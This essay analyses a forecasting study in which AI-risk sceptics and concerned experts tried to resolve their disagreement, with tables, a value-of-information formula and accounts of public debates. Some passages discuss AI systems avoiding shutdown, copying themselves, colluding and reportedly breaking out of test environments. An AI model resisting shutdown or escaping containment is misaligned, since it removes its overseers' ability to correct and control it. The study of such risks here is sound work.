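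Everyone forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
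| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Much of the small movement in the table came from events outside the project. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. Some responded to what they learned in the project. One went from 65% to 55% after discussions made it seem more likely that an AI could take over without killing everybody.

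The sceptics revised their forecasts in both directions. One deferred to the others, doubling a forecast after seeing that most people's were higher. Another saw perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that it was already too low. This reasoning is correct, because a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later. The same sceptic then raised the forecast again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

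FRI chose sceptics who had already heard the case for concern during a tournament without being persuaded, and concerned people whom colleagues recommended as good at presenting that case. These participants should be harder to sway than most people, so the result is weak evidence of how 80 hours of argument would affect someone undecided.

### How to score a possible crux

The participants and FRI came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that will have an answer by the end of 2030. FRI turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, with two versions for each of three subjects. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four.

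FRI wanted to know how much each answer would be expected to move a person's forecast. Let $U$ be the catastrophe and $C$ the event the question asks about. The value of information (VOI) is

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U|C),\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg C)\,D\big(P(U|\neg C),\,P(U)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far a new forecast $q$ is from the old forecast $p$:

$$D(q,p) = q\log_{10}\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_{10}\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

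A question scores well if its answer would change the forecast a lot and the person isn't already sure what the answer will be.

Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the page that holds the project's data, gives the example of a sceptic with the alias Eve. She sees a 15% chance that, before 2030, AI will have a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks and a security breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her forecast of catastrophe is 3%, and it would stay the same if this happened. It must also stay the same if this doesn't happen, because her current forecast is the weighted average of the two. Both values of $D$ are therefore zero, so the answer has no value to her as information about catastrophe, however alarming the attacks would be.

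For contrast, here is an invented case. Another forecaster also starts at 3% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens she will go up to 11%, and if it doesn't she will go down to 1%. These numbers are consistent, because $0.2 \times 11\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 3\%$. Her score is

$$0.2 \times D(0.11,\,0.03) + 0.8 \times D(0.01,\,0.03) \approx 0.2 \times 0.0288 + 0.8 \times 0.0040 \approx 0.0090.$$

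She would learn the most from a question whose answer told her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The same formula gives that question a value of about 0.0585, so her own question gives her about 15% of the maximum.

The percentage is the better figure for comparing the two groups. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic score because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But $D$ is about 0.0002 for the smaller rise and 0.0015 for the larger one, so the raw score ranks the larger rise higher. As percentages of the maximum, the values are about 5% and 0.8%, which matches the researchers' intended order.

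### The best cruxes they found

The table shows some of the questions and each group's median answers. "If yes" is the group's median forecast of catastrophe assuming the event happens. The two groups' starting forecasts were roughly 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | If yes: concerned | If yes: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
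| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

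Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would give a lot of weight to superforecasters becoming worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their forecasts at all. "They seem to think very differently to me", one said. Even the most informative questions had only 2.4% of the maximum information value for the median concerned participant and 1.2% for the median sceptic. Several often-debated subjects, including short-term growth and compulsory testing of AI systems, had no information value for the median person in either group.

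A question's answer can inform both sides and still leave them as far apart as before, so FRI also calculated how much each answer could be expected to narrow the gap between each sceptic and each concerned participant. Among the questions due by 2030, the one that most often ranked first was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both of its versions.

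To see how modest "best" is, take the pair FRI uses as its typical case, Blake (a sceptic at 0.2%) and Yael (concerned, at 22.9%). They start 22.7 points apart. If the testers find these abilities, Yael will go up to 30.5% and Blake will barely move, so the gap will grow to about 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael will come down to 19.4% and the gap will shrink to 19.2. FRI combines their two opinions of how likely the finding is into a single figure of 22.2%, which makes the expected gap

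$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7.$$

The two sides should be about one percentage point closer after seven years. On FRI's logarithmic scale, the gap would shrink by 5.35%, which is rounded to "about 5%" in the study's abstract.

Most of the expected convergence comes from the case in which testers find nothing alarming and the concerned side becomes a little less worried, so the two sides would not be meeting in the middle. The median sceptic would multiply their forecast by ten if testers did find these abilities, but gives that a 1% chance, so this case adds little to the average.

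The wording of the shutdown condition could also cause trouble in 2030, when people who disagree about AI could easily disagree about whether a model had met it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong pointed out that a leading model runs on specialised hardware, and that one version of the condition would require work that takes a team of human engineers.

### What has been settled since

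Most of the questions stay open until about 2030 and can only resolve before then as "yes". One already seems to have met the conditions for a "yes". Its list of mathematical problems included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, one of which was the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians working with AI proved it in November 2026. For the question to resolve formally, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers has to agree that AI supplied the key pieces.

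The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, which counts slightly in favour of their forecasting. The achievement has changed many people's timelines, but it barely affects the disagreement over whether AI will destroy us. In 2023, the median concerned participant said they would put that risk at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. The median sceptic's figures were 0.12% and 0.10%.

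The crux about copying, resources and shutdown is harder to judge. The models that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 showed that AI can get into places it isn't supposed to be. But the question requires all three abilities, and on the evidence of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the answer is still "not yet". The report judged that current systems would have to get much better at resisting shutdown before they could escape human control.

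### Why the gap lasted

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations. The first was Alexander's, that the groups hadn't understood each other. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups' lists matched well. For the sceptical side, both groups wrote that extinction needs many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. For the concerned side, both wrote that nobody knows how to align AI and that companies have reasons to be careless.

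A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) EA Forum post noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out a claim in the original, that *survival* needs many things to go right. The whole dispute is arguably over whether catastrophe or survival requires many separate things to happen. FRI also never asked participants whether their opponents had understood them, and some complained that their opponents hadn't. The theory that the two sides disagree because they misunderstand each other therefore looks weak, but it hasn't been ruled out.

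The scores for the cruxes show that different expectations about the next few years also explain little of the disagreement. FRI didn't ask how people would react if several surprising events happened together, which might change their views much more than any single event would.

Different expectations about the long run explain much of the disagreement. Both groups were confident that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that some tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely.

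FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a world in which the typical person is miserable.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

People often cite this as hidden agreement, since the totals of 40% and 30% are close. I'd be careful with it.

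The set of outcomes mixes extinction with widespread unhappiness, and a forecast for the year 3000 is close to a guess. On the narrower question of whether AI will deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, the median forecast was 12% among the concerned and about 0.02% among the sceptics. Still, many sceptics called their own figures worryingly high, and one said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance should lead to the same policy.

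The last explanation was that the groups had different pictures of how the world works. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned participants also trusted long theoretical arguments more, while the sceptics wanted to see the danger demonstrated.

Readers of the EA Forum post disagreed about how to interpret that. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to supply a theory, while a sceptic can point to the record, so taste has nothing to do with it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them, and that this one's failure to move a group of proven forecasters even to 1% or 2% is a bad sign. That is a fair point against near-certainty, but it is weaker because the same kind of forecaster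 was ten years out on AI's performance at the Mathematical Olympiad.

### A test for ordinary arguments

Few people will spend 80 hours on an opponent's view. A shorter exchange can still be judged by whether each side stated the other's view in a way the other would accept, said what would change its own mind, and addressed what the other side said would change theirs.

The Munk debate in Toronto in June 2023 was on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The audience supported the motion by 67% to 33% before the debate and by 64% to 36% afterwards. The sceptics won because the organisers award victory to the side that gains votes.

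Speakers in this format answer each other in rebuttals, but nothing requires them to restate an opponent's case or say what would change their minds, and debaters trying to win a vote have good reasons not to. The motion also has no date or probability, so a person who puts the risk at 2% could honestly vote either way. A net shift of three points could result from many people changing sides in both directions, or from a few who voted only once.

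LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued on Twitter that April, and needed only two or three posts to find a crux. LeCun said that engineers could make an AI pursue the objectives they gave it, and that choosing objectives in line with human values was easier than Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky answered that he had never doubted a capable AI would pursue its objectives, and that the entire problem was getting the right ones into it.

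LeCun then compared the task to corporate law, which already governs entities more capable than any individual. Yudkowsky listed what would have to be true for the comparison to hold, such as AIs being no better than companies at colluding with one another. LeCun replied that people had wildly exaggerated the problem and that the existential risk crowd kept calling him stupid, rather than taking the conditions one by one. Yudkowsky had made a calm answer harder by accusing him of staking everyone's life on the comparison. Neither man said what would change his mind.

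### The joint article

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by Asterisk in November 2025, is the best of the less formal exchanges. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect its effects to be more like those of electricity or the internet. The researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted it from conversations with both sides, and everyone rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views, so it passes the first part of the test about as well as any exchange could.

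Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and that a secret burst of AI-driven AI research would be dangerous. They also accepted that AI behaves like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, and that strong AGI arriving within ten years would not be normal.

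Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if strong AGI is built and deployed within the decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. The *AI 2027* side gave no equally clear condition that would count against its own view. A reader asked what evidence from the next two or three years would move each side most, but the article defers that question to planned joint work on ways to tell the two futures apart. It therefore passes half of the second part of the test and hardly attempts the third.

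In July 2025 Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. This fits FRI's result, but it also shows that agreement between opponents doesn't guarantee accuracy. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. They also agreed that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. A year later, Kokotajlo's group put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Unless Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views as much, the two sides now disagree strongly about the near term.

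### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

In Dwarkesh Patel's debate of 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo each gave a probability that self-improving AI would outdo every human expert before 2029. Erdil said 20% and Kokotajlo said over 50%. The Munk debate had no dated event to which both sides assigned a probability.

Numbers like these don't pass the test by themselves, since a forecast isn't a statement of what would change the forecaster's mind. But the outcome will still favour one forecast over the other. If the event happens, it will favour Kokotajlo's by a factor of at least 2.5 (50% against 20%), and if it doesn't, Erdil's by at least 1.6 (80% against 50%). Neither result would settle whether such an AI is dangerous, and a listener who wants to judge the exchange should look for the earlier signs that each man would accept as evidence against his own view.

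### Why it is hard to stand in the middle

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that splitting the difference between the two sides is harder than it looks, because each position is a set of connected beliefs and not a point on a scale. In the joint article's example, *AI 2027* treats research as the main obstacle to strong AGI, and AI can take over research inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor place the obstacle outside the laboratory, because they think a system has to learn from being used in the real world, which can't be rushed. They regard AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together. Averaging the two sides' dates for AGI therefore doesn't produce an account in which both are right.

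Suppose one account puts AGI between 2028 and 2035, the other puts it after 2060 (the dates are invented), and someone considers the two equally likely. Their median estimate falls between 2035 and 2060, when AGI would not arrive under either account. The sensible summary is "probably soon or much later", but that makes a poor headline, and both camps claim or attack anyone who holds this view.

I think the argument proves less than it seems to, though.

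People can reach intermediate positions by reasoning about causes instead of averaging forecasts. Someone can accept that AI will soon automate AI research and still expect slow progress wherever data has to come from hospitals, factories or experiments. Such a person might give a median of 2040, like Erdil's.

### What would explain so little movement

Different background assumptions are the explanation for the disagreement with the most direct support. FRI asked 22 participants how "transformative" growth, defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year before 2070, would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no difference. The concerned group split six to five, with six saying it would lower the risk. Some took such growth as proof that people could control very powerful AI, and others as proof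 that very powerful AI had arrived. If people interpret the same event in opposite ways, seeing more events won't necessarily bring them closer to agreement.

The slow arrival of evidence also matters, and for sceptics the reason is partly arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to their estimate ever reaching 1%, so any question about the next few years will seem unlikely to move their estimate far. They could still revise it a lot if something they thought unlikely happened.

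The case for identity rests mainly on each group's deference to its own side. This evidence is suggestive, but Rosenberg and colleagues think the deference is more likely informational, since people whose judgement you trust have probably seen something important if they change their minds. The study can't separate the two explanations, but an experiment could do so by showing participants the same new evidence and varying which group they believe found it convincing.

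Finally, the participants may have been reasonable. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people can't disagree if they start from the same assumptions and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. These groups started from different assumptions, so the theorem doesn't imply that they should converge. Suppose both see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. The sceptic goes from 0.1% to about 1%, and the concerned person from 25% to about 77%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but the gap between their estimates has tripled in percentage points.

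Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs to some extent, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Many came away with a better idea of when each theory holds, roughly as FRI's participants did after their 80 or 31 hours.

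People can reasonably persist in a disagreement, so a failure to converge in eight weeks isn't evidence of bad faith. But forecasts of 0.0001% and 55% can't both be good. The sceptics said in 2023 that demonstrations would move them more than theory. Now that models have broken out of their test environments, asking the same 22 people again would be a simple way to test whether that was true.
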